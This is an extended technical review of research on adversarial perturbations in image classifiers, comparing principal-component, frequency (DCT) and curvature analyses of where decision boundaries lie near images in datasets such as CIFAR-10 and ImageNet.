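The top band's small share is much less striking when compared with the last column. "Under about 1%" could mean twice the even share or a small fraction of it, so this figure alone does not show that perturbations avoid the top components. It does show that they are not concentrated there, although the top version of the claim requires them to be.

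The lowest band's collective share of the perturbation is large because the band contains so many components, as Mouton recognises. It holds 40% to 80% of the perturbation, but on CIFAR-10 an even spread across components would put 58% to 83% there, so the size of the share doesn't show a strong preference for low-variance directions.

The upper end of the range may come from SVHN, where Mouton found that the middle components contribute less than in the other tasks. Mouton's elbow rule keeps only three components for SVHN, compared with five for CIFAR-10. If the variance of SVHN images is more concentrated in general, the middle band has fewer components and the lowest band has more.

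### Absolute values and squares

Mouton's formula adds absolute values, which makes a perturbation look more spread out than it is. If one coefficient is 1 and 99 others are 0.1, the absolute values sum to 10.9, and the large coefficient accounts for 9% of the total. The squares sum to 1.99, so the large coefficient accounts for 50% of the perturbation's energy (its squared length).

Energy shares are better than absolute shares for comparison with margins. If the boundary is flat, a band's share of the energy equals the squared ratio of the full margin to the margin within that band, while absolute shares have no such relation to margins.

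Mouton reports no energy shares, but one can estimate them by assuming all coefficients within a band are equal. The next table gives these estimates for bands of 16, 700 and 2,356 components, a plausible division for CIFAR-10, with 1% of the absolute share in the top band.

| Absolute share of the lowest band | Energy in top band | Energy in middle band | Energy in lowest band |
|---|---|---|---|
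| 40% | 1% | 87% | 12% |
| 60% | 2% | 58% | 41% |
| 80% | 2% | 16% | 82% |

The lowest components could thus account for between an eighth and four fifths of the squared length. Real coefficients vary within each band, which would change these numbers but not remove the sensitivity. Whether the lowest components together matter much depends on the network and on whether one uses absolute values or squares.

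The conclusion about the middle band is better supported. Squaring enlarges differences between components, so a peak in the average absolute coefficients will normally become a sharper peak in energy. The negative conclusion about the top band also holds, because the share per component did not peak there in any network. The distance to the boundary along the top components remains uncertain from these data alone. In the first row of the table, an absolute share of 1% corresponds to a margin about 10 times the full margin, which is nearer than the 14 times expected in a random 16-dimensional subspace. A share of 0.2% would put the boundary at about 48 times the full margin. The first blocks had the largest margins in the Task 4 curve, which suggests the smaller share.

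Dividing by each image's largest coefficient also biases the averages towards images with widely spread perturbations, which favours the band with the most components. The divided values sum to 10.9 for the perturbation with one large coefficient and 99 small ones, but to 100 for a perturbation with 100 equal coefficients, so the second image has about nine times as much influence on the result. Dividing each perturbation by its length and averaging the squared coefficients would avoid both problems.

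### What similar shares do and do not imply

Within each task, the three networks have similar distributions of shares, except that the least accurate network differs somewhat in Tasks 2, 4 and 9. The similarity gives some support to the idea that the data determine where boundaries are near. The exceptions show that training or architecture also matters, because all three networks in a task share the same principal components.

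Mouton connects the similarity to transferability, the tendency of a perturbation that fools one network to fool others. Mouton argues that if perturbations for different networks lie in similar directions, a perturbation for one should work on another. But the shares discard signs. Two perturbations can have identical absolute coefficients on every component and still be perpendicular, if about half the energy lies in components where their signs differ. The shares are also averages over 10,000 images, so two networks could have the same average shares while using different components for each image. Checking the explanation would require comparing the signed perturbations image by image.

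The decomposition is more informative about a remark by the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, that perturbations probably point towards the average image of another class. Mouton expects such a move to lie mainly along high-variance directions, so the small share of the top components is evidence against Goodfellow's remark. Mouton also considers the results consistent with the theories that perturbations leave the data manifold, that they exploit non-robust features, and that boundaries form small dimples around the manifold. The results fit these theories only loosely, because a low-variance component may carry information about the class, and the shares cannot show whether a network uses that information or merely fails to ignore noise.

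### Detectors that use the lowest-ranked components

Eight years before the thesis, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* that adversarial images place abnormal emphasis on low-ranked principal components. Their detector uses this by measuring the variance among an image's last whitened coefficients, which on CIFAR-10 are those from rank 2,500 onwards.

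They scored this variance by the probability that it is larger for a random adversarial image than for a random clean one. On CIFAR-10, the score was 100% for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, and 92.8% for a method that takes many smaller steps. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has somewhat larger images, the scores were 100% and 92.4%.

Whitening inflates low-ranked coefficients, which explains much of the apparent conflict with Mouton's results. The variances in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* imply that a typical standard deviation along the last 1,024 components of CIFAR-10 is about 1/480 of that along the first 16. Whitening therefore enlarges coefficients at the bottom of the ranking about 480 times as much as those at the top.

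*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically why low-ranked components help a detector. If the perturbation is independent of the image, the variance of perturbed images along a component is at most λ, the variance of clean images along it, plus the squared length of the perturbation. Such a perturbation can therefore raise the variance by a large factor only where λ is small. In the paper's plots for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distributions of clean and adversarial images are indistinguishable along three major components but clearly different along three of the least significant.

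By the same reasoning, a perturbation can be detected even if it doesn't favour low-ranked components. Suppose CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 and a perturbation changes each one by 8/255, the largest change that Cheng and colleagues allowed in those plots. If the energy of this change is spread evenly over all components, the variance along the last 1,024 rises to about 27 times its normal value, while the variance along the first 16 rises by about 0.01%.

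The size of a perturbation also affects how easy it is to detect. The single-step perturbations in Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 experiment changed each pixel by 10/255, for a total length of about 2.2. An evenly spread perturbation of length 0.1, roughly the typical distance to the nearest boundary, would raise the variance along the last 1,024 components by only 9%, which is hard to detect in a single image.

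Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that adversarial examples can be confined to the first principal components. They also found that adversarial examples differed from normal images in the late components on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Unusual weight on late components is therefore not a necessary feature of adversarial examples.

Cheng and colleagues offer one piece of evidence for a real preference. They compared perturbations from the fast gradient sign method with Gaussian and uniform noise, and found that the adversarial ones came much closer to the theoretical maximum along the least significant component. Part of the gap may come from how they scaled the noise, since uniform noise with the same maximum change per pixel has only a third of the energy. The fast gradient sign method may also contribute, because it replaces a smoothly varying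 gradient with its sign at every pixel. This creates abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and such fine patterns belong to the low-ranked components. Mouton's method doesn't take the sign and looks for the shortest distance to the boundary, so its perturbations are a better guide to the directions in which the boundary is near.

Other work also links adversarial perturbations to low-ranked components. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) applied PCA to the signals in the first convolutional layer of a ResNet18, an 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. Clean and adversarial inputs looked similar along the first ten components and differed along those with little variance. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) argues that perturbations favor low-ranked components because people would notice noise in the most significant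 ones. Its detector randomly changes an image along the least significant components and uses the altered copy to judge whether the image is close to a decision boundary. This test can work whichever components the original perturbation lies in, as long as the image ended up near the boundary.

### Components of a single image

PCA on a large collection of photographs takes a lot of computation because the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of pixel values. *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by applying PCA to one image at a time. It treats the 224 rows of an ImageNet photograph as 224 data points, each with 672 values (224 pixels in three colours), which gives up to 224 components per image.

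The (k, p) point measures how much of the image a network needs to keep its prediction. To find it, one removes the image's principal components one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and feeds each reconstructed image to the network. k marks where the original prediction stops being the top one, and p is a probability that the network assigns at that point.

Jere and colleagues computed these points for three ImageNet networks (Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG19) and three attack methods, using 100 adversarial images for each combination. A simple classifier given only k and p separated adversarial from clean images with 94.81% accuracy when its training and test images came from the same network and attack. Across different networks and attacks, accuracy averaged 93.36%. The method needs images with many rows, so they consider it unsuitable for networks with small inputs.

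These components differ from Mouton's because they come from the rows of a single photograph, so each photograph has its own. A high-ranked component describes a horizontal pattern that varies strongly from row to row in that photograph. The (k, p) point therefore can't show whether boundaries are near along the directions in which a dataset varies most.

The (k, p) point also does not measure how much of a perturbation lies along each component. An image that has barely crossed the decision boundary may revert to its old label after almost any change, including the loss of some fine detail. This fragility would produce an unusual (k, p) point whatever the direction of the perturbation.

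Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022) repeated the experiment in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, and their results support that reading. They called the original results "highly optimistic" and noted that Jere and colleagues had not reported their attack settings. The repeat experiment tested a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet photographs, using 400 to train a linear detector and 100 to test it.

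| Attack method | Test accuracy of the linear detector |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99% |
| DeepFool | 84–85% |
| Fast gradient sign | 64–81% |
| Projected gradient descent | 59–80% |

The Carlini–Wagner method searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation. In every one of its adversarial images, removing components until the prediction changed brought back the correct label. The correct class already had the second-highest score in 96.4% of them, before the removal of any component, as one would expect just across the boundary. (Gupte and colleagues also summarise Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding as higher weight on the "large" principal components. This matches the original only if "large" refers to the rank number and not to the variance.)

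### Newer and larger networks

Nobody seems to have published a decomposition like Mouton's for a large modern network, so Mouton's conclusions are based on classifiers with at most 12 layers. The closest recent studies measure related quantities instead.

For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) splits adversarial examples by spatial frequency instead of by principal component. The parts that mislead the networks are mostly low and middle frequencies. Broad, low-frequency patterns have the most variance in photographs, so the perturbations of transformers may lie along higher-variance components than those of Mouton's small convolutional networks.

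*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares the top principal components of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the weights of a network in which a separate set of linear layers determines which parts are active. The hyperplanes of these layers align more closely with the top components after standard training than after adversarial training. One might expect the opposite if low-variance directions were the whole problem, because adversarial training would then shift the weights towards the top components. But these hyperplanes are internal to the network, and their alignment may differ from that of the decision boundary.

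Perturbations are more concentrated when the components are computed from the perturbations themselves instead of from the images. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies PCA to perturbations as they appear in a network's hidden layers. Between 0.3% and 11.5% of the components account for half of the perturbations' variance, depending on the network and attack. Perturbations may therefore share a few strong directions that have small coefficients on many of the images' principal components, although hidden layers and pixels may behave differently.

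Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks as well as larger models. They started from random noise and adjusted each image until the network confidently assigned it to a chosen class. They computed the principal components of many such images and compared them with those of natural images from the class. On CIFAR-10, the two sets of components aligned little better than chance. For conventionally trained networks, this is weak evidence about decision boundaries, because the adjusted images still look like noise and vary almost equally in nearly every direction. With variances so similar, PCA would return nearly arbitrary components even if the adjustments favoured particular directions.

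## Margins measured by image frequency

The small networks in the competition benchmark have distant boundaries along the top principal components. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw an apparently opposite pattern for larger photographs. They sorted directions by spatial frequency (how finely a pattern varies across an image) and found the nearest boundaries at low frequencies, where photographs vary most. They take this as evidence that networks form boundaries only along directions that help separate the classes.

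### One useful direction in a hundred

Their first test uses artificial data in which one of 100 directions determines the class and the other 99 contain noise. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 points and, for comparison, a logistic regression (a linear classifier). The table gives the median margins at 1,000 points.

| Where the search may move | Dimensions | Deep network | Logistic regression |
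|---|---|---|---|
| Useful direction | 1 | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All noise directions | 99 | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Random subspace of the noise directions | 3 | 102 | 193 |
| Random subspace of all directions | 3 | 27.9 | 12.1 |

(The published formula places the classes at +5 and −5, which would make the first margin 5. Both classifiers came out near 2.5, so the classes were probably 5 apart.)

The boundary is about 40 times as far away in three noise directions as along the useful one. The margin in a random subspace falls in between because the subspace always overlaps slightly with the useful direction. A badly chosen basis can therefore hide large differences in margin. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in a random basis, they found about the same margin in every subspace.

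The deep network still responds somewhat to noise. Its boundary within the 99 noise directions is 12.4 away, not much more than the noise's typical length of about 10. Some response is unavoidable even for a linear classifier, because a finite training set contains chance correlations between noise and labels.

In this dataset the useful direction is also the one with the most variance. A second artificial dataset in the same paper separates the two properties, although Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built it to show how small changes in the training data reshape a boundary. Either of two directions is enough to tell the classes apart. Along the first, the classes sit at +ε and −ε, and one flat boundary separates them. Along the second, they alternate in twelve clusters spaced 10 apart, so a classifier using it needs eleven boundaries. The other 98 directions contain noise with a standard deviation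 of 1.

For ε below 0.2, the network used the alternating clusters and hardly responded to the first direction. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to using only the first direction. For ε between 0.5 and 1, that direction has the least variance in the dataset, and the alternating one has over a thousand times as much. The nearest boundary therefore lay less than 1 unit away along the lowest-variance direction, even though the highest-variance direction also separated the classes and would have allowed a margin of about 5. At least in this case, the network relied on the feature that was easiest to use, which made it considerably less robust.

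### Cosine patterns as approximate principal components

Nobody knows the useful directions of real photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The DCT expresses a square image as a sum of cosine patterns arranged in a grid. Counting from zero, the pattern in row i and column j has i half-waves from top to bottom and j from left to right. The top left pattern is uniform brightness, and the bottom right is a fine checkerboard. The patterns are perpendicular and have unit length, so the distance between two images is the same in DCT coordinates as in pixels.

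*Spectral Networks and Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (2013) briefly explains why these patterns resemble the principal components of photographs. The covariance between two pixels depends mostly on the distance and direction between them, and hardly at all on their position in the image. The eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are waves. Because nearby pixels are more alike than distant ones, low-frequency waves have more variance than high-frequency ones, and the variance falls roughly with the square of frequency. Ranking components by variance is therefore almost the same as ranking them from low to high frequency.

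Principal components match frequency patterns only approximately. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), the principal components of 400,000 small image patches look much like DCT patterns, but the relation is rigorous only as images become infinitely large. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) matched each principal component of whole images to the wave it most resembles and found that components with lower variance correspond to higher frequencies. Colour also affects the order, since brightness patterns generally vary more than colour patterns of the same frequency.

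### Margins from low to high frequency

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues slid a square window down the diagonal of the DCT grid and measured the margin within each block of patterns. The windows were 8 by 8 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 16 by 16 for ImageNet. Counting three colour channels, each block has 192 of the 3,072 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and 768 of the 150,528 on ImageNet. All blocks for a dataset are the same size, so their margins are comparable. The search is a version of DeepFool restricted to the block. Unlike Mouton's version, it doesn't keep pixel values within the permitted range, so it can easily reach a distant boundary, but some of the points it finds are not valid images.

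For a small MNIST network and an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median margin was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, it varied much less with frequency. Other architectures gave similar curves on the same dataset, as did blocks away from the diagonal.

The ImageNet result is stronger than it looks because the ResNet-50's nearest boundaries are at low frequencies even though pixel distance favours low-variance directions, which here are the high frequencies.

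Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude from the even curve for CIFAR-10 that the network uses features across the full spectrum. But the variances in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* imply that the standard deviation of CIFAR-10 images is more than a hundred times larger at the lowest frequencies than at the highest. If the margins are about equal in pixels, then in standard deviations the boundary is more than a hundred times as far away at the highest frequencies as at the lowest. The network may well use fine detail, but a typical fine pattern contributes far less to its ordinary decisions than a typical coarse one.

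### Changing the data and the training

The margins could reflect the architecture instead of the data, since convolutional networks might respond to coarse patterns whatever the training images contain. To check this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues flipped the DCT grid of every image horizontally and vertically, which swaps low and high frequencies, and trained new networks on the altered images. These images look like noise to people, but a ResNet-50 still classified 68% of the altered ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76% for the original network.

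On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins moved with the data, and the nearest boundaries now lay at high frequencies. The new curves were not exact mirror images of the old ones, so architecture probably has some influence too. On CIFAR-10, the change was hard to see because the original curve was nearly even. The experiment is good evidence that the data largely determine which frequencies have the nearest boundaries. It does not show which property of the data is responsible, because flipping the grid moves the variance and the class information together.

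In a second intervention, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on blurred CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies, a quarter of the total. A DenseNet-121 trained this way became almost insensitive to the missing frequencies. In the highest-frequency block, 95% of test images had a margin above 5. The network's accuracy on ordinary test images was 89.7%, compared with 93.0% after normal training. Two other convolutional networks, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19, lost between four and five percentage points.

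They conclude that high frequencies in CIFAR-10 contain discriminative features and that removing these features made the network insensitive to changes at those frequencies. However, blurring removes all variation at those frequencies, whether or not it helps classification. Gradient descent changes a linear classifier's weights only along directions in which the training images have some content, so the weights would not change at the missing frequencies even if blurring had removed only noise. A cleaner test would randomly swap high-frequency detail between images of different classes, which would preserve the variance but remove its link to the label.

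The result was more dramatic when the normally trained DenseNet-121 was tested on blurred images: it classified only 27% of them correctly. But blurring is a large change compared with most adversarial perturbations. The frequencies it removes hold between 1% and 2% of the variance, so for typical pixel values it moves an image a distance of roughly 1.4 to 2. This is several times the distance at which Paiton and colleagues found the nearest boundary for most images.

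Experiments in the supplement show that networks can leave useful information unused. With the lowest 14 by 14 frequencies removed from MNIST, a ResNet-18 still classified 98.7% of the digits correctly, so the remaining frequencies are enough to identify almost all of them. Yet networks trained on ordinary MNIST have distant boundaries at high frequencies. A large margin therefore doesn't show that a direction is uninformative, though a small one may indicate a feature that the network uses. In another experiment, a network was trained on both blurred CIFAR-10 images and copies containing only the highest 16 by 16 frequencies, which correspond mostly to components ranked beyond 1,000. It classified 57% of the high-frequency copies correctly. After further training on the blurred images alone, its accuracy on those copies dropped to 10%, which is chance, and its boundaries at high frequencies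 disappeared. The boundaries returned when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put the high-frequency copies back into the training set.

The last intervention, adversarial training, increased the margins at all frequencies, but most at high ones, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is surprising because the perturbations used to train the CIFAR-10 network had almost all their energy at low frequencies. On ImageNet, the high-frequency margins were also much larger than any training perturbation even before adversarial training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that moving the training points slightly in one direction can make the network stop using a feature in a perpendicular direction, as happened abruptly in their second artificial dataset.

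Adversarial training counts against the claim that the data's variance alone determines a network's weak directions. The perturbations for CIFAR-10 had a length of at most 1, so adding them barely changes the variance at low frequencies, and the principal components stay practically the same. Yet the margins go from nearly even to strongly uneven. After adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 margin curve also follows the data when the frequencies are flipped, which it did not clearly do after normal training.

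Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, offer a mechanism by which training could tie margins to frequency content. In a simplified convolutional network with L linear layers and one channel, each layer multiplies every frequency by its own weight. The network's overall weight v for a frequency is the product of L such weights. Training with weight decay penalises the sum of their squares, and the cheapest way to produce a given v costs

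L|v|^(2/L).

With one layer, this is an ordinary squared penalty, and the classifier that minimizes it uses every informative frequency a little. With two or more layers, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the frequency where the classes differ most. Deeper networks should therefore concentrate on fewer, stronger frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10, a high-pass version of CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity followed the frequency content of the training images, more closely in deeper networks and in those trained with substantial weight decay.

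In this simplified account, the weight a frequency receives depends on how much the classes differ at that frequency, measured in pixel values. A frequency with a lot of variance but no class information would receive no weight, and a faint one would receive little even if it were perfectly informative. This would explain why ImageNet networks have distant boundaries at high frequencies even though Ramesh and colleagues could train networks to more than 60% accuracy on any single frequency band of ImageNet.

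### What "low frequency" means in a large photograph

Low-frequency patterns on ImageNet are not necessarily top principal components. One can estimate a pattern's rank by counting the patterns with a lower frequency. If variance depends only on distance from the top left corner of the DCT grid, and the three colour channels behave alike, a pattern at distance r has a rank of about 3(πr²/4 + r). The farthest pattern in the first 16 by 16 block, at position (15, 15), has an r of 21.2 and a rank of about 1,100. Ranks in the second block on the diagonal run from about 1,300 to 4,700.

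Nearly all of the 768 dimensions in the lowest-frequency block on ImageNet therefore rank within the first 1,000 or so, but only about 100 of them rank in the first 100. A nearby boundary anywhere in the block makes the block's margin small, so the low end of the ImageNet curve would look the same whether the boundary was near along component 5 or along component 500. If a 224 by 224 photograph is shrunk to the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the finest patterns in the smaller picture correspond to patterns among the lowest 32 by 32 frequencies of the original, which are the bottom 2%.

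This makes the ImageNet result compatible with the middle version of the claim, which concerns ranks 100 to 1,000, but doesn't confirm it, because the curve doesn't separate those ranks from the first 100. Attacks in smaller low-frequency subspaces give a somewhat finer view. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet images with perturbations restricted to the lowest frequencies. The next table converts their mean squared errors into lengths and adds the estimated ranks and the random-subspace baseline.

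| Frequencies allowed | Dimensions | Estimated highest rank | Success rate | Length relative to unrestricted attack | Expected in a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 3,600 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| Lowest 14 × 14 | 588 | 850 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| Lowest 7 × 7 | 147 | 200 | 56% | 2.4 | 32 |

In every row the boundary is far closer than it would be in a random subspace of the same size, which supports Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. If the boundary were flat, these margins would put about 40% of the minimal perturbation's squared length in the 2,352 lowest-frequency dimensions, which are 1.6% of the total. About 17% would lie in the lowest 588 and another 23% in the next 1,764, so more than half of the low-frequency part would come from patterns that rank from the high hundreds into the thousands.

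The concentration per dimension is still greatest at the lowest frequencies, which fits a broad form of the top version. But within the lowest 147 dimensions the attack failed on 44% of images, so for many photographs it could not reach a boundary within the first couple of hundred components. (The last two lengths are not comparable. Removing directions can only lengthen a minimal perturbation, so the apparent lack of an increase must come from averaging over fewer, easier images or from an imperfect search.) None of these subspaces is small enough to test the first ten components, where Mouton and colleagues found the most distant boundaries.

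On CIFAR-10, the same calculation puts the first 8 by 8 block at ranks 1 to about 260, and the first ten components make up only a twentieth of that block. If a flat boundary didn't depend on those ten at all and depended equally on the rest, the block's margin would increase by less than 3%. So the even curve is consistent with the boundary being far away along the very top components.

The results at the other end of the ranking are harder to reconcile. The last block covers ranks from about 2,600 to 3,072, and its margins are not much larger than those elsewhere. But Mouton and colleagues found that margins rise beyond rank 1,000, and in Mouton's decomposition each of the lowest components accounts for a small share of the perturbation. The pixel limits, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not impose, could account for some of the rise, but they don't explain the small shares. The networks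 also differ. The DenseNet-121 is deeper than any network in the competition benchmark and perhaps relies more on fine detail.

### Attacks and noise at chosen frequencies

Earlier frequency studies often fixed the size of a perturbation and counted errors instead of looking for the nearest boundary. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, restricted attacks on ImageNet networks to the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen DCT frequencies. Low-frequency attacks worked best. Adversarially trained networks were roughly as vulnerable to them as undefended ones, which fits the finding that adversarial training mainly raises high-frequency margins. On CIFAR-10, low frequencies gave no advantage. An attack limited to the lowest 8 by 8 frequencies fooled an adversarially trained network on 37% of images, compared with 55% for an unrestricted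 attack.

For undefended ImageNet networks, however, the unrestricted attack beat the low-frequency one, as expected, since it could search more directions. Low-frequency perturbations can reach nearby decision boundaries, but the 60% of squared length outside Guo and colleagues' largest subspace suggests that the shortest path to a boundary also involves other frequencies.

The results in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) seem to contradict all this. Yin and colleagues added a single wave of fixed norm to each image and recorded how often the network misclassified it. Normally trained networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

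Part of the conflict is over which frequencies count as "lowest". Yin and colleagues' ImageNet plot covers frequencies of up to 31 full waves across the image (62 half-waves), which is only the lowest 8% of the spectrum. Most of the first block measured by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues lies near the centre of that plot, but its outer patterns may already be in the region where errors are common. We would expect a robust centre surrounded by sensitive frequencies if boundaries were distant along the top components and closer along lower-ranked ones.

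The measurements also differ in kind, because the plot is closer to a test of unusual inputs than to a map of nearby boundaries. Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within a distance of 0.25 for nearly every image, but the waves on CIFAR-10 had a length of 4, at least 16 times as far. The flat approximation is of little use that far from an image. A wave of length 4 is an ordinary amount of variation at the lowest frequencies but far more than usual at high frequencies. This difference between the measurements may also explain a disagreement about adversarial training. Yin and colleagues found that it makes networks less robust to noise at the lowest frequencies, while Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found larger margins there.

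Yin and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and found that their energy was spread evenly over all frequencies. That agrees well with the even margins of the DenseNet-121. After adversarial training, the perturbations moved to low frequencies.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argued that the frequencies at which networks are vulnerable depend on the dataset. They attacked networks at one frequency at a time and found CIFAR-10 networks most vulnerable at high frequencies, but ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet networks most vulnerable at low to middle ones. They applied the DCT to patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which distinguishes 64 frequencies. A 224 by 224 photograph has 784 such patches, so with three colours the lowest frequency alone spans 2,352 dimensions. Their "low frequency" therefore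 includes components ranked in the thousands.

One of their checks suggests that image size alone does not explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They shrank the ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet images, trained new networks and again found the greatest sensitivity at lower frequencies. If only size mattered, the greatest sensitivity should have shifted towards high frequencies as the images got smaller. The number of pixels affects how frequencies translate into ranks, but the content of the images evidently matters too. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training reduced accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet, which suggests that CIFAR-10 classes are easier to recognise from fine detail.

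Later work mostly supports this dependence on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while those trained on Tiny-ImageNet were sensitive mainly to low ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) computed sensitivity from the gradient and found that it varied with training method and architecture as well as dataset.

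### Vision transformers and other recent models

Almost all of these measurements come from convolutional networks. The recent evidence on vision transformers is less direct because it concerns perturbations of a fixed maximum size rather than the distance to the decision boundary in each frequency block.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* compared accuracy on clean and adversarial images after removing all frequencies above a cut-off. When only low frequencies remained, convolutional networks were almost equally accurate on both, but three transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on the adversarial images. The paper attributes attacks on transformers mostly to low and middle frequencies. The test shows which parts of an existing perturbation cause errors, but an attack that changes every pixel by up to 8/255 need not resemble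 the smallest perturbation that would cause an error.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) plots the frequency content of perturbations for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The normally trained ImageNet model depended less on high frequencies than the normally trained CIFAR-10 model, so the contrast between the two datasets seems to extend to transformers. The ImageNet model also depended more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained version did. The plots scale each spectrum to its own maximum, so readers can compare shapes but not distances.

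For models that process both images and text, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for low-frequency attacks and 82% for high-frequency ones on 400 samples, and concludes that no single band is responsible for the vulnerability. But the attacks could again change each pixel by up to 8/255, which may be enough to go well past the boundary in both bands, so the success rates could be nearly equal even if the margins were very different. Applying the block-by-block search of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues to a large transformer would settle this, ideally with blocks small enough to separate the first 100 ranks from the next 900.

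## Directions taken from the network instead of the data

Principal components and cosine patterns do not depend on a trained network. Another approach is to find the directions to which a trained network's predictions respond most, then measure how much the data vary along them. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, took the first of these steps for several convolutional networks. They concluded that a network is most vulnerable along the same directions it uses to classify. This is close to the claim about useful directions, but it does not use variance as a measure of usefulness.

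They use "principal directions" as differential geometry does, for the directions along which the decision boundary bends most and least. These have nothing to do with PCA, so "curvature directions" is a less confusing name.

### How curvature singles out directions

The method comes from research on universal perturbations, which are single patterns that change a network's prediction for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) asked why these patterns can be so small in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. Flat decision boundaries would allow small patterns if the shortest paths from different images to the boundary all lay in a low-dimensional subspace. In deep networks, that subspace has too many dimensions to fully explain the small size, and they attribute the rest to the boundary's curvature.

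An image that moves parallel to a flat boundary never reaches it, but it can reach a boundary that curves towards it. The boundary y = 1 − x²/4 from the earlier example is 2 away along x, and a sharper bend towards the image would bring it closer. Suppose the boundary is 1 away from every image and bends towards most of them, with curvature κ, along the same m directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that there is then a universal perturbation of length roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ. They also found such shared directions in real networks.

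Jetley and colleagues find the curvature directions for a class such as "frog" by starting with the images that the network assigns to other classes. They use DeepFool to move each image to the boundary with "frog", where they compute the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the frog score minus the score of the image's original class. They then average these matrices over all images and compute the eigenvectors of the average. If an eigenvalue is positive, moving either way along its eigenvector favours "frog"; if it is negative, moving either way favours the original class; and if it is near zero, the boundary is flat in that direction. Because the boundaries of these networks consist of flat pieces, Jetley and colleagues estimate curvature from the difference between gradients at nearby points.

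In one CIFAR-10 network, adding faint diamond stripes to an image of a deer changes the prediction to "frog", and the same stripes do this to most other images. As the stripes get stronger, the frog score follows almost the same curve for every image, apart from a shift up or down. The curve is roughly symmetric, so subtracting the stripes has much the same effect as adding them. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a pattern because a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds.

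This symmetry may explain why curvature is related to the effect of small perturbations, which depends on slope. If the score along a direction is κs²/2, where κ is the curvature and s is the image's coefficient along that direction, the slope is κs. The network is then sensitive along that direction only if both the curvature and the images' coefficients are large. Among directions with equal curvature, sensitivity would be greatest along those in which images vary most.

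Jetley and colleagues noticed the connection between curvature and slope and switched to a simpler method. They computed a DeepFool perturbation for each image, stacked the perturbations in a matrix and took its singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD gives perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the perturbations' total energy lies along each. The method is essentially PCA on the perturbations instead of the images.

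### Three tests

The first test measures which directions a network needs to classify images. Jetley and colleagues kept the d most strongly curved directions for each class, projected every image onto the subspace they span, and measured the network's accuracy on the projected images. In many cases, a fairly small number of directions with either positive or negative curvature was enough to determine most of the predictions. The flattest directions were much less useful. For the most curved directions, accuracy was almost the same on training and test images, so the network had not simply memorised patterns in those directions.

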